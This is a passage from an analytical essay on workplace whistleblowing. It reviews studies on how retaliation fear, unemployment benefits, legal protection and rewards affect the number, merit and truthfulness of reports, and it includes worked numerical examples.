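People may also report more because they think it will do more good. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied a change that involved no new protection or reward. OSHA issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a fixed amount, but not about those whose penalties fell just below it. Heese and Leonelli compared counties where a release named a local employer with counties in the same state where an employer in the same industry had broken the rules but received a penalty too small for a release.

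The data cover 554 releases between 2003 and mid-2023. After a release, workers in the same industry and county sent OSHA about 15% more complaints, and the effect disappeared after about six months. A typical industry in a county produced only 0.79 complaints a month, so each release led to about 0.7 extra complaints, or roughly 400 across all the releases.

A press release could encourage complaints by raising *p*, the chance that workers think OSHA will act. It could also reduce *k*, the effort of reporting, by telling them how to complain, or help them recognise a violation. Heese and Leonelli found evidence for all of these:

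- Complaints rose after releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, which suggests that some workers hadn't known about it.
- The effect was stronger when a worker's complaint had started the case, as one would expect if the release showed that OSHA listens.
- Complaints rose only on subjects related to the published violation. If workers had simply gained confidence in OSHA, complaints on other subjects should have risen too, so some of them probably learned that a familiar practice was illegal.

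The increase occurred mainly in states with high union membership. Heese and Leonelli take this as a sign that publicity does little where workers fear retaliation. In the formula for the reporting threshold, raising *p* by 10% lowers the threshold by about 9%, whatever the retaliation cost. But where that cost is high, the threshold may start so high that few violations come close to it, so lowering it would add few reports. Unions could also have passed on the news, which would make the difference weaker evidence about fear.

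The extra complaints don't seem to have been weaker than usual. They led to about 172 inspections, or 43 for every 100 complaints, compared with 47 per 100 beforehand. Heese and Leonelli also calculate that the releases prevented 144 injuries, but this is doubtful. They put the fall in injuries at 0.48%, which would mean only one or two fewer. Preventing 144 would require a 48% fall, which 400 complaints seem unlikely to have caused.

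### Reports inside the company

Nearly all of this evidence concerns external reports, although most people go to a manager first. Some of it should apply to internal reports too. A dismissed worker loses as much whichever channel they used, so better unemployment benefits ought to encourage both kinds of report. The effect could even be larger for internal reports, because managers usually know who complained to them, which raises *q* and makes a reduction in *L* matter more.

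External reports can increase without more people speaking up. Of every 100 workers who complained in Weil and colleagues' survey, about five went to an agency. If two others took their complaints to an agency instead of a manager, agency complaints would rise by 40% and the total wouldn't change. External reports can also fall while more people speak up, because a company that makes internal reporting safe and fixes the problems will probably generate fewer complaints to OSHA.

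Experiments give more direct evidence. In *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, Guthrie and Taylor (2017) presented 295 American adults with a high or low threat of retaliation and asked whether they would report fraud internally. Those who faced a low threat were more willing to report, and trust explained at least part of the difference. The participants had no real job at risk, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

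Promising protection may not be enough to increase reporting. Wainberg and Perreault tested the explicit assurances against retaliation that many large companies give their staff. The assurances had the opposite of their intended effect, according to the American Accounting Association, which published the experiment, plausibly because describing forbidden reprisals makes people think about them. Florida Atlantic University said the results should lead companies to reconsider such reminders. An employer's promise reduces employees' estimate of *q* only if they believe it, whereas they can count on unemployment benefit even if they distrust their employer.

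## Does fear of retaliation screen out weak reports or silence serious ones?

Fewer people report when they have more to lose from retaliation, but fear could still be useful if it mainly stopped people from reporting trivial or doubtful matters. Researchers can't examine reports that nobody made, but they can measure how the merit rate (the share of remaining reports that are upheld or settled) changes when people have more to lose.

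### How the threshold changes the merit rate

Suppose 100 incidents happen at a company in a year, spread evenly in severity from 0 to 10. An investigator upholds every report of an incident with a severity of 6 or more, so 40 are serious enough to be upheld if reported. All employees have the same reporting threshold.

| Reporting threshold | Reports | Reports upheld | Merit rate | Serious incidents nobody reports |
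|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 67% | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 10 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 does no harm, because it removes only ten reports that the investigator would have rejected. Raising it from 5 to 7 removes the last ten weak reports along with ten serious ones. The merit rate rises both times and reaches 100% at a threshold of 7, so a manager who judged the reporting channel by that rate would rate it highest when a quarter of the serious incidents go unreported.

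Real employees have different thresholds, which makes fear a worse filter. Suppose people with a threshold of 4 witness half of the incidents at each level of severity, and people with a threshold of 7 witness the other half. Together they make 45 reports, and the investigator upholds 35 of them (78%). That is almost the same merit rate as when everyone had a threshold of 5, but five serious incidents now go unreported. Whether a serious incident is reported depends partly on how much the witness has to lose, which has nothing to do with the incident.

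Investigators can also uphold only what somebody can prove. Suppose one incident has a severity of 9 and a 10% chance that a report leads to action, while another has a severity of 5 and an 80% chance. Multiplying severity by the chance of action gives 0.9 and 4. Someone who needs at least 2 to justify the risk will report only the less serious incident. The merit rate will look good because people are reporting what is easy to prove.

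### An internal complaint, then a charge

*Why is Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, American Economic Review, March 2026) is the main empirical study of this question. It examines whether people in the United States report sexual harassment more selectively when losing a job would hurt them more. The reports are formal complaints, called charges, filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Most people who file them are victims, so they gain directly if the harassment stops.

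Very few victims file a charge. An earlier draft of Dahl and Knepper (2022), *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, compared anonymous surveys with the agency's records and found that at least one in 28 American workers experiences sexual harassment at work each year, but only one in 11,000 files a charge, or about one charge for every 390 victims. Only a quarter to a third of victims even tell a supervisor or union representative, and 2–13% file a formal complaint, according to research by Jennifer Berdahl and Lilia Cortina summarised in UBC News' *Not just Fox* (2017).

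The published model has two stages. The employee first decides whether to complain inside the company, which may respond by dismissing her. She then decides whether to file a charge with the EEOC. The agency notifies the employer within ten days of receiving a charge, so she can rarely stay anonymous.

It is easiest to begin with the later decision, because she will think about it before making the earlier one. In the notation used so far, an employee who still has her job will file a charge if

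*qB* + (1 − *q*)*pB* + *g* > *qL* + *k*

Here *B* is the value to her of ending the harassment, *p* is the chance that the charge ends it if she keeps her job, and *g* is the compensation she can expect. The term *qB* is included because dismissal would also end the harassment. Someone who reports fraud against customers gets no such benefit from being dismissed.

Her loss from dismissal is the gap between her wage and her outside option:

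*L* = *w* − [*jw′* + (1 − *j*)*b*]

where *w* is her present wage, *j* the chance that she finds another job, *w′* the wage it would pay and *b* her unemployment benefit. If jobs become scarce, *j* falls. If the state cuts benefits, *b* falls. Either change raises *L*, so the harassment has to be worse before she will file.

The worker in the earlier example earns $800 a week and would receive $320 in benefit if dismissed. Suppose that filing a charge carries a 50% chance of dismissal, that she would then have a 60% chance of finding a job at $700, and that the charge has a 30% chance of ending the harassment if she stays. Suppose also that the effort of filing is equivalent to losing $20 a week, and that she would receive no compensation. If dismissed, she can expect an average of $548 a week, a loss of $252. She files if ending the harassment is worth at least $225 a week to her.

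- If a recession cuts her chance of finding a job to 40%, the threshold rises to $283.
- If the state instead cuts her benefit by 35%, to $208, the threshold rises to $259.

An employee already fired for complaining has no job left to protect. In the model, her decision to file a charge then depends on the likely compensation and the effort of filing, and no longer on her prospects outside the company.

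A dismissed employee's outside option did matter when she first complained to the company. A worse outside option raises the threshold for complaining because dismissal would hurt her more, and because the possibility of going to the EEOC later is less useful to her if she is less willing to act on it. Fewer people with minor cases therefore complain internally, and the charges that dismissed employees go on to file become more serious on average. This matters in practice because about 62% of the charges in the published data included a dismissal.

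In the draft, Dahl and Knepper assume that the chance of dismissal is the same however severe the harassment is. If that chance rose steeply with severity, the merit rate could fall. The model also leaves out people who lose their jobs for an unrelated reason and only then decide to report.

Compensation does little to offset the risk. Payouts through the EEOC average about $6,000, whether or not the charge involves retaliation. For the worker above, that is less than eight weeks' wages.

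### Merit rates when jobs are scarce

The EEOC counts a charge as having merit if the employer settles, if the employee withdraws it after receiving a benefit, or if the agency investigates and finds reasonable cause. Harassment is illegal only if it is frequent or severe enough to create a hostile workplace, or if it leads to a decision such as dismissal. A charge can therefore describe real harassment and still fail, so merit is a rough measure of severity as long as the agency's standards stay the same.

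Dahl and Knepper used 194,883 sexual harassment charges from 1995 to 2016 to measure how the merit rate within a county changed with local unemployment, after allowing for changes over time that affected every county. The merit rate rose by 0.29% for each additional percentage point of unemployment. This increase is proportional, so an average merit rate of 25.5% would rise to about 25.57%.

The results differ with other measures of unemployment and between versions of the study. In the table below, a commuting zone is a group of counties within which people typically travel to work.

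| Measure of unemployment | Dahl and Knepper, 2022 draft | Dahl and Knepper, published article |
|---|---|---|
| Number unemployed, by county | – | 0.29% |
| Number unemployed, by commuting zone | – | 0.29% |
| Number unemployed, by state | 0.98% | – |
| Number unemployed, by state and industry | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Unemployment rate, by county | – | 1.59% |
| Unemployment rate, by commuting zone | – | 3.01% |
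| Unemployment rate, by state and industry | 1.04% | 0.71% (not distinguishable from zero) |

All the estimates are positive, but the largest is ten times the smallest. During the Great Recession, US unemployment rose from 4.5% to 10%, which would have raised the merit rate by only 0.4 percentage points on the smallest estimate and by about four on the largest.

County unemployment had almost no effect on the merit rate of charges unrelated to harassment. This is evidence against some other explanations for a higher merit rate in recessions. If the EEOC had become more sympathetic, for example, those charges should have benefited too. The contrast is weaker when unemployment is measured by state and industry, with estimates of 0.52% for sexual harassment, 0.48% for other harassment and 0.33% for the remaining charges.

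Quick settlements don't seem to explain the result, although they would count as merit and employees who are short of money might accept them. Findings of reasonable cause rose by about 0.6% for each percentage point increase in unemployment, while settlements hardly changed.

Layoffs are harder to rule out as an explanation. Many people lose their jobs in a recession. They then have less to fear from filing a charge, and their charges may differ from those of people still employed. When Dahl and Knepper controlled for layoffs in the state and industry, the estimate fell from 0.52% to 0.23% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Overall, the unemployment results fit the idea that people become more selective, but the effect is small and somewhat fragile.

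### North Carolina's benefit cut

A cut in unemployment benefits is a cleaner test, because it makes dismissal more costly for workers without weakening employers' finances. In July 2013, North Carolina reduced its maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. This roughly halved the most a claimant could receive in total, to $7,000.

The new rules then shortened the duration further as unemployment fell, to as little as 12 weeks. Dahl and Knepper (2026), in *Unemployment Insurance, Starting Salaries, and Jobs*, put the average reduction in the maximum total benefit at 64%. The state's unemployment fund had run out of money, but so had the funds of 27 other states that didn't make permanent cuts. The decision therefore seems to have been driven more by politics than by the local job market.

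Dahl and Knepper compared sexual harassment charges in North Carolina with those in southern states that did not cut unemployment benefits. Before the cut, 21.1% of North Carolina's charges had merit. Afterwards, the merit rate rose by 6.7 percentage points relative to the other states, an increase of 31.8%. The estimate in the 2022 draft was nearly identical, at 7 points, or 33%. It was about 8 points when the draft compared North Carolina with a weighted mix of states chosen to resemble it.

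Only about half of the 7 points was an actual rise in North Carolina. In the draft, the state's merit rate after the cut was 24.7%, or 3.6 points higher than before. The rest comes from a decline in the other southern states that North Carolina didn't share. Merit rates had been falling in both places as the economy recovered, so it is reasonable to expect North Carolina's would have kept falling without the cut. But the size of the effect depends on that assumption.

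Six other states shortened their benefits by an average of 30% without reducing the weekly maximum. When Dahl and Knepper pooled all seven states, the merit rate rose by 3.5 points among charges involving dismissal or other retaliation. It rose by 1.6 points among the remaining charges, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An effect about half as large as North Carolina's is plausible because most of these states made much smaller cuts.

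The benefit cut had a far larger effect than unemployment did, for reasons that are less clear. The rise in North Carolina was about 16 times what the county estimate implies for the whole Great Recession. In the draft, Dahl and Knepper point out that people value benefits more when unemployment is high, and the rate was still around 9% when the cut was passed.

Wages may also have contributed. In their work on salaries, Dahl and Knepper found that starting pay at North Carolina workplaces fell by 5.5% relative to the same companies' workplaces in other states. If the hypothetical worker also earned 5.5% less in her next job, on top of the benefit cut, her threshold would rise from $259 to about $277. But employment at those workplaces also grew 1.3% faster, so a new job may have been easier to find. These changes are far too small to explain a sixteenfold difference.

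### More fear or more harassment?

If people became more selective and nothing else changed, the number of charges should have fallen. Dahl and Knepper estimate that charges in North Carolina fell by only 2.3% relative to the other southern states, with a margin of error running from a 16% fall to a 13% rise. Unemployment had no clear effect on the total either.

The merit rate was 31.8% higher and there were 2.3% fewer charges, so about 29% more charges had merit. Fear alone can't explain that increase because, as in the example with 100 incidents, a higher threshold for reporting can only reduce the number of upheld reports or leave it unchanged. Unless the result is due to chance, which the wide margins of error allow, serious harassment must have been more common.

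Dahl and Knepper expect harassment to get worse when employees are more afraid to report it. In their model, preventing harassment is costly for employers, partly because some harassers are highly productive, and a company will tolerate harassment as long as it doesn't expect anyone to go to the EEOC. When employees become more afraid, the company can tolerate worse behaviour without facing a charge. The merit rate then rises both because employees report more selectively and because the harassment is more serious.

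They accept that their data can't separate these two causes. Extending the earlier example shows why:

| | Starting point | Employees more afraid, 20% more incidents | Employees no more afraid, eight incidents become serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Reporting threshold | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Reports | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Reports upheld | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Merit rate | 67% | 80% | 80% |
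| Incidents nobody reports | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The EEOC would see 60 charges and a merit rate of 80% in both cases, even though employees hide 50% more incidents in one case than in the other.

In the draft, Dahl and Knepper argue that a rise in the merit of complaints indicates more silence either way, because employers behave worse only once employees have become less willing to report. This is plausible for the benefit cut, which gave managers no other obvious reason to harass people more, but less convincing for recessions, which could make workplaces worse in several ways.

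The draft also estimates how many charges were lost. North Carolina's workers filed 778 charges after the cut, and 192 had merit. Adding 307 charges without merit would bring the merit rate back down by 7 points, so the reform would have suppressed about 28% of the charges that would otherwise have been filed. Dahl and Knepper call this estimate conservative because it assumes that none of the missing charges had merit. But that assumption also means that fear silenced no serious cases. If one in ten of the missing charges had merit, there would be about 705 missing charges, 70 of them serious. We can't tell from the merit rate which estimate is closer to the truth. A 28% loss is also too large to fit the observed change in volume, unless new harassment produced enough new charges to fill most of the gap.

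The mix of charges gives some further evidence of fear. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, charges that involved neither dismissal nor retaliation fell by about 4.8%, while the rest fell by only about 1%. People who still have their job and haven't suffered retaliation have the most to lose by filing, so the model implies they should be the first to hold back. But companies dismiss more people in recessions, which would move some charges from the first group to the second.

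### Google searches and workplace surveys

Measuring silence properly requires a record of incidents that doesn't depend on reports. In the draft, Dahl and Knepper used the number of Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" across the United States from 2004 to 2016, which employers can't punish if they don't know about them.

Searches closely followed unemployment. When the unemployment rate rose by 10% (from 5% to 5.5%, for example), searches rose by 12.2% and charges to the EEOC rose by 1.3%. After adjusting for the season and longer trends, the increase in searches was slightly larger and the increase in charges almost disappeared. If searches rise in step with harassment, around nine-tenths of the additional harassment went unreported.

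That is a big assumption, because managers, students and lawyers also search for the phrase, and people who have just lost a job may look up their rights because they are thinking of suing. The data are also national and cover only one severe recession, so anything else that changed in those years could have affected the result. The searches support the view that harassment rose while reporting didn't keep up, but the nine-tenths figure deserves little weight.

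Grittner and Johnson's immigration study covers a different kind of report, safety complaints, and has a better independent measure, injuries. It found that complaints fell while injuries rose. If fear had screened out only trivial complaints, employers would have had little reason to let safety decline, so some of the missing complaints were probably about real dangers.

### Workplaces with more male managers

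Dahl and Knepper also matched charges to data on who works at each company. In the draft, women filed more charges where a larger share of managers were men, even after the researchers accounted for the share of men in the whole workforce. A larger share of those charges also had merit. Dahl and Knepper conclude that such workplaces have more harassment and that women there are more afraid to report it.

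The published article also finds that male management strengthens the effect of unemployment. Where the share of male managers was 25 points higher, each point of unemployment raised the merit rate of sexual harassment charges by about an additional 0.3%, roughly as much as the average effect across all counties. The article found no such pattern for other discrimination charges, or for racial harassment in workplaces with more white managers.

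This fits the idea that people hold back most when they expect managers to side with the harasser. But like the main result, it might instead reflect harassment getting worse in these workplaces when jobs are scarce. Folke and Rickne's anonymous survey, which carried no risk of retaliation, didn't find the link with male supervisors that appears in the charge data.

### When a higher merit rate means something else

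The same researchers interpreted a rising merit rate differently in *Age Discrimination across the Business Cycle* (Dahl and Knepper, 2023), which studied charges from people who said an employer had dismissed them or refused to hire them because of their age. For each percentage-point increase in unemployment, dismissal charges rose by 3.3% and hiring charges by 1.6%. The merit rate also rose, and they concluded that discrimination had increased.

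People who had already lost the job or never had it had little to fear from retaliation. With fewer jobs available, they also gave up less by spending time on a charge. They should therefore have been more willing to file weak charges, which would lower the merit rate. The merit rate rose instead, so employers had probably become more discriminatory.

A higher merit rate is good evidence of worse conduct when the threshold for reporting has probably fallen. But if the threshold has probably risen, as we would expect among employees who fear dismissal, the higher rate could come from silence, worse conduct or both.

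### More reports can uncover more wrongdoing and still lower the merit rate

In the study by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, safety complaints and recorded violations both rose after unemployment benefits increased. This is compatible with a lower threshold bringing in weaker reports. If the threshold in the earlier example falls from 7 to 4, employees make 30 more reports, of which the investigator upholds 10 and rejects 20. The merit rate falls from 100% to 67%, but the investigator finds 40 serious incidents instead of 30.

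The merit rate falls whenever the additional reports are weaker on average than the existing ones, even if many of the new ones reveal real violations. The drop can be small. The extra complaints that followed OSHA's press releases led to inspections almost as often as earlier complaints had.

The findings conflict more on the number of reports. Safety complaints rose when benefits rose, but harassment charges barely fell when North Carolina cut benefits. This may be because managers can start treating workers worse as soon as they seem less likely to complain, which creates new incidents to report, whereas the condition of machinery and scaffolding changes more slowly. No study has tested this explanation directly.

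A lower threshold also costs money. If each investigation costs $5,000, the 30 additional reports cost $150,000 to investigate, or $15,000 for each of the ten serious incidents they reveal. That could be worth paying if the incidents are dangerous. But the last ten reports, which arrive as the threshold falls from 5 to 4, reveal nothing serious, so the $50,000 spent investigating them is wasted. These are honest reports of minor incidents, and deliberately false reports raise separate problems.

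In principle, some fear could save this money. If every employee had a threshold of 6, they would report all 40 serious incidents and nothing else. But this would require everyone to judge severity as the investigator does and have the same amount to lose. An employer can't adjust the threat of retaliation that finely, and it has other ways to discourage weak reports, such as explaining what counts as a violation.

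Judging a reporting channel therefore requires the number of reports, the merit rate, and a separate estimate of how much wrongdoing there is. The number of reports can also mislead on its own. Between 2000 and 2015, sexual harassment charges to the EEOC fell by 37%, while the share of charges involving retaliation rose from 52% to 72%. Harassment might have become less common, but employees may also have had more reason to keep quiet.

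An anonymous survey can provide the missing estimate, although people differ in what they count as misconduct. If a survey at the hypothetical company suggested that about 40 serious incidents had occurred, and the investigator had upheld 30 reports, about a quarter of the incidents would never have reached the investigator, even with a merit rate of 100%.

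## Do legal protection and rewards bring in false reports?

When insiders have less retaliation to fear, they make some honest reports of minor matters that they would otherwise have kept to themselves, but critics of whistleblower protection worry more about false reports. If reporting protects employees from being fired, someone about to be fired for poor work has a reason to file a report. In a 1996 book on New York City's administration, Anechiarico and Jacobs wrote that some poor performers file whistleblower claims "to keep their jobs as long as possible".

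### Reporting to keep a job

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, built a model of this problem and tested it in a laboratory. The model has four steps:

1. An employer decides whether to break a rule for profit.
2. An employee sees what the employer did and decides whether to report it.
3. A prosecutor, who sees only whether there is a report, decides whether to investigate. An investigation always reveals the truth.
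4. The employer decides whether to dismiss the employee.

In the model, half the employees are less productive than the person who would replace them. Without protection, the employer will dismiss them whatever they do. They have nothing to lose by reporting and nothing to gain by lying, so the model predicts that they report all misconduct truthfully. The more productive half risk a job they would otherwise keep, so they report only if undetected misconduct bothers them enough.

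Suppose the law now forbids employers from dismissing anyone who reports. Productive employees can then report misconduct safely. Less productive employees have an incentive to report every time, whether or not the employer is guilty, because only a report will save their job.

The prosecutor then has to decide whether reports are still worth investigating. In the experiment, investigating an innocent employer cost the prosecutor 20 points and leaving one alone cost nothing. With a guilty employer, the prosecutor lost 10 points by investigating and 20 by doing nothing. If a share *x* of reports is true, investigating pays when

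−10*x* − 20(1 − *x*) > −20*x*

which means *x* > 2/3. Mechtenberg and colleagues' main predictions assume that reports stay reliable enough for prosecutors to investigate all of them. On that assumption, protection should uncover more misconduct and deter some of it.

### What happened in the laboratory

The researchers recruited 648 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, and paid them according to their results. Participants played 30 rounds in changing groups of four, and the fourth person suffered a loss whenever the employer broke the rule. The main comparison was between 120 people who played without protection and 120 who played with it.

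| | No protection | Any report protects |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct reported by less productive employees | 76% | 97% |
| Misconduct reported by productive employees | 64% | 89% |
| False reports by less productive employees, when the employer was innocent | 23% | 81% |
| False reports by productive employees, when the employer was innocent | 14% | 38% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
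| Share of reports investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Share of misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Employees reported more misconduct under protection, but prosecutors responded to fewer reports, and the drop in responses was slightly larger than the rise in reporting. Misconduct didn't fall: employers with a less productive employee broke the rule 38% of the time without protection and 39% with it. Among employers with a productive employee, the rate was 42% without protection and 56% with it, though that larger difference could be due to chance.

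Protection worked better in a second pair of sessions. Here the replacement was no more productive than the weaker employees, so employers had little reason to dismiss them unless they reported. Without protection, these employees now risked their jobs by reporting, and they reported only 48% of misconduct. With protection, they reported 95%. Prosecutors again investigated a smaller share of reports, down from 94% to 65%, but the chance that misconduct by these employees' employers would be both reported and investigated still rose from about 45% (0.48 × 0.94) to 62% (0.95 × 0.65). Misconduct by these employers fell from 50% to 32%. In the main sessions, the chance that misconduct would be both reported and investigated had fallen from 71% to 63%.

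Protection therefore did more good where more people had been silent. Most real workplaces are probably closer to that case, or have far more silence, since surveys find that only a small minority of affected workers go to a regulator.

The experiment also made false reports unusually attractive. They cost the employee nothing, and the instructions described a report as asking the prosecutor to investigate, so sending one about an innocent employer wasn't clearly a lie. Productive employees had no financial reason to send false reports, yet under protection they did so 38% of the time. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where an accusation can damage the accuser's career. The experiment is therefore better evidence that protection increases false reports than of how large the increase would be outside the lab.

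### Reasonable belief or proof

The researchers protected any report in the main experiment to imitate the usual legal rule. American and British law generally protects employees who reasonably believe that wrongdoing has occurred, even if they are mistaken. A nurse who finds drugs missing from a cabinet and reports a theft stays protected even if it turns out that the pharmacy had moved them. The alternative is to protect her only if an investigation confirms the theft.

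Mechtenberg and colleagues also tested the stricter rule, comparing it with one that protected anyone whose report the prosecutor investigated, whatever the investigation found. Requiring proof cut false reports from 72% to 19% among less productive employees and from 27% to 5% among productive ones. It hardly affected reports of real misconduct, and the share of reports that were true rose from 54% to 76%.

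Prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both versions, which is odd because they lost points on the average investigation when 54% of reports were true and gained points when 76% were. They also investigated more often without protection, when fewer reports were true. In an earlier version of the study, also called *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) attributed the prosecutors' caution to false reports. By 2020 they had concluded that false reports couldn't be the whole explanation, and suggested that prosecutors underrate reports when protection exists. The stakes may also have been too small for prosecutors to learn much, as the average gain or loss from investigating a report was under four points, worth about a quarter of a euro.

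Requiring proof looks better in the laboratory than it would outside, because the laboratory investigations never failed. The hypothetical engineer at an AI developer faced a retaliation cost of $230,000. Assuming that legal protection works perfectly whenever it applies, her cost falls to zero if a reasonable belief is enough. If she needs proof, and sees a 60% chance that investigators will find it, her expected cost is still $92,000, although she is telling the truth.

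She would also have to wait. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German nurse in elderly care who truthfully reported her employer and lost her job. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. The researchers therefore don't recommend the stricter rule as a policy.

### What an investigator can do about false reports

In a hypothetical company, insiders make three true reports a year and one false one. Protection raises the true reports to eight and the false ones to 12, so the share of reports that are true falls from 75% to 40%. Before protection, an investigator who acts only when a report is more likely true than false would act on all four reports and find three cases of wrongdoing. With protection, she would act on none of the 20 and find no wrongdoing.

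She can avoid this by checking each report cheaply before deciding whether to investigate. She might ask for dates and documents, or compare the claim with the company's existing records. Suppose a check costs $200 and a full investigation costs $5,000. Suppose also that, after the checks, she rejects nine of the false reports and, by mistake, one of the true ones.

| | Reports investigated | Share true | Cases found | Total cost |
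|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before protection | 4 | 75% | 3 | $20,000 |
| After protection, no investigations | 0 | – | 0 | $0 |
| After protection, everything investigated | 20 | 40% | 8 | $100,000 |
| After protection, with preliminary checks | 10 | 70% | 7 | $54,000 |

With the checks, she finds more than twice as many cases as before protection, at about $7,700 each instead of $6,700. The checks don't have to be very good. If they let through a share *a* of the true reports and a share *b* of the false ones, most of the remaining reports will be true as long as 8*a* > 12*b*, which means a true report must be more than one and a half times as likely to pass as a false one.

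Her 50% rule may also be too strict. If uncovering a case is worth $20,000 to the company, a $5,000 investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding something exceeds 25%, and she should have investigated all 20 reports even without checks. If a report concerned a danger to life, that threshold would be much lower.

Another shortcut would be to ignore reports from poor performers. In the Hamburg experiment's main protection sessions, the published rates imply that about 75% of reports from productive employees were true, but only about 43% of those from less productive ones. The prosecutors couldn't see which employees were productive. A real investigator could look at performance reviews, but checking the claim itself is safer, because the employer writes the reviews and would learn that a bad one discredits a whistleblower in advance.

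### Paying for results

A reward offsets the loss from retaliation instead of preventing it. Because the whistleblower receives the reward *R* only if the report succeeds, the decision to report becomes

*p*(*B* + *R*) > *qL* + *k*

Without a reward, the engineer would report only if she valued action at $800,000 or more. A $500,000 reward lowers that threshold to $300,000. Her employer is still as likely to punish her, but the money also compensates her for harm that a court would struggle to detect, such as an informal blacklist.

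Rewards also differ from job protection because they require a successful case, whereas under a reasonable-belief rule a plausible report can protect a job whether or not it is true. If a true report has a 30% chance of success and an invented one has a 2% chance, a $500,000 reward is worth $150,000 on average to the honest employee and $10,000 to the dishonest one. The dishonest employee still has an incentive to lie, and it grows with the reward. Amanda Rose, a law professor, thinks outright fabrication is unlikely to be common under the US programme for financial tips. She worries more that a large reward will lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious.

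Simple comparisons suggest that rewards lead employees to expose more fraud. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) cites research by Dyck, Morse and Zingales on fraud at large American companies. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in industries where False Claims Act rewards were available, such as health care, and 14% elsewhere. But those industries may differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't measure how many weak claims the rewards attracted.

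### When American courts made rewards larger

Dey and colleagues found a better test in the same False Claims Act data that they used to measure whistleblowers' losses. The 94 federal district courts belong to 12 regional circuits, and a ruling by a circuit's appeals court binds the district courts below it. Three rulings raised what whistleblowers could expect to earn in some regions but not in others:

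- In 1994, the Ninth Circuit limited the government's power to influence settlements in cases it had not joined. Whistleblowers and companies gained more freedom to negotiate.
- In 2002, the Eighth Circuit decided that damages could exceed the amount named in the original complaint.
- In 2007, after an appeal to the Seventh Circuit, penalties far larger than the damages became possible there.

Filings in the affected district courts rose by 6.9% relative to other courts. The average court received only 2.88 suits a year, so this is about one extra suit per court every five years. Filings in other courts didn't fall, so whistleblowers weren't simply moving their cases to courts with higher rewards.

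Dey and colleagues conclude that the larger rewards did not mainly produce meritless suits. Department of Justice investigations became 36.5% longer, an increase of about five months on an average of 409 days, whereas the department should have dismissed more suits quickly if the rewards had mainly attracted weak claims. The share of suits that the government joined also rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3% (both apparently percentage points).

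The results are hard to reconcile with a large increase in false claims, but they don't prove that the additional suits were strong. Suppose that 27 of every 100 suits settled before a ruling. After the ruling there would be 107 suits, of which 30%, or 32, would settle. That is five more settlements from seven more suits, an implausibly high success rate for the additional suits alone. Some suits that whistleblowers would have filed anyway must also have done better, as one would expect if the rulings improved whistleblowers' bargaining position.

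To check whether the government had become more active in these regions, Dey and colleagues looked at fraud suits it brought without a whistleblower. Those changed much less. But the Ninth Circuit's ruling applied specifically to settlements between whistleblowers and companies, so this check can't rule out that the ruling made weak cases easier to settle.

The share of employees who had reported internally before suing didn't fall, although critics had also expected rewards to make employees bypass their own company. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a drop of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. This rules out a large decline among people who sued, but not among employees whose employers fixed the problem. Suits from employees who bypassed the company were no weaker, and about 30% of them settled, compared with 25% of the others.

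Rewards may also deter fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced payments for tips to American financial regulators. According to the Chicago Booth business school, Berger and Lee found that the estimated probability of fraud then fell by up to 22% at companies that had not previously faced a state whistleblower law. They based this estimate on a statistical score, not on proven frauds.

### Rewards, penalties and accurate courts

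Buccirossi and colleagues point out that a legal system can punish lying as well as reward the truth. In their model, the employee receives *R* if a court convicts the company and pays a penalty *F* if it acquits. The court wrongly convicts an innocent company with probability *a* and wrongly acquits a guilty one with probability *n*. If the effort of reporting is negligible, an employee will report real wrongdoing when

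(1 − *n*)*R* − *nF* > *qL*

and will make a false report when

*aR* − (1 − *a*)*F* > *qL*

A good programme makes it worthwhile to report real wrongdoing but not to make a false report. If nobody retaliates, setting the penalty for a report the court rejects equal to the reward for one that leads to a conviction is enough, as long as the court is right more than half the time both when the accused is guilty and when the accused is innocent. Retaliation complicates this because it hurts the whistleblower whether or not the court convicts.

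Take the engineer's retaliation cost of $230,000, and suppose the court convicts 10% of innocent companies and acquits 30% of guilty ones.

| Reward | Penalty needed to prevent false reports | Penalty at which true reports stop |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | None | True reports don't pay even without a penalty |
| $500,000 | None | $400,000 |
| $5 million | $300,000 | $10.9 million |

She will not report for the money unless the reward is at least about $329,000. More severe retaliation would raise that amount. Between $329,000 and $2.3 million, no penalty for false reports is needed, because the employer would retaliate against a liar too. Above $2.3 million, even a false report is worth the risk unless the law punishes it. Few employees could pay a $300,000 penalty, so Buccirossi and colleagues argue that programmes with large rewards need criminal penalties for fabrication.

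In the simplest version of the model, honest employees are also penalized when a guilty company is acquitted. Buccirossi and colleagues later add a second trial, in which the court decides separately whether the employee lied. The second trial matters for the engineer, who may be right but lack proof. A penalty for every unsuccessful report would defeat much of the purpose of a reasonable-belief rule.

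Courts might demand stronger evidence from witnesses who stand to gain from a reward. Suppose this reduced wrongful convictions from 10% to 2% but raised wrongful acquittals from 30% to 70%. The engineer's $500,000 reward would then be worth $150,000 on average, less than her retaliation cost, so she would keep quiet. If the standard is too lax, however, employees also accuse innocent companies.

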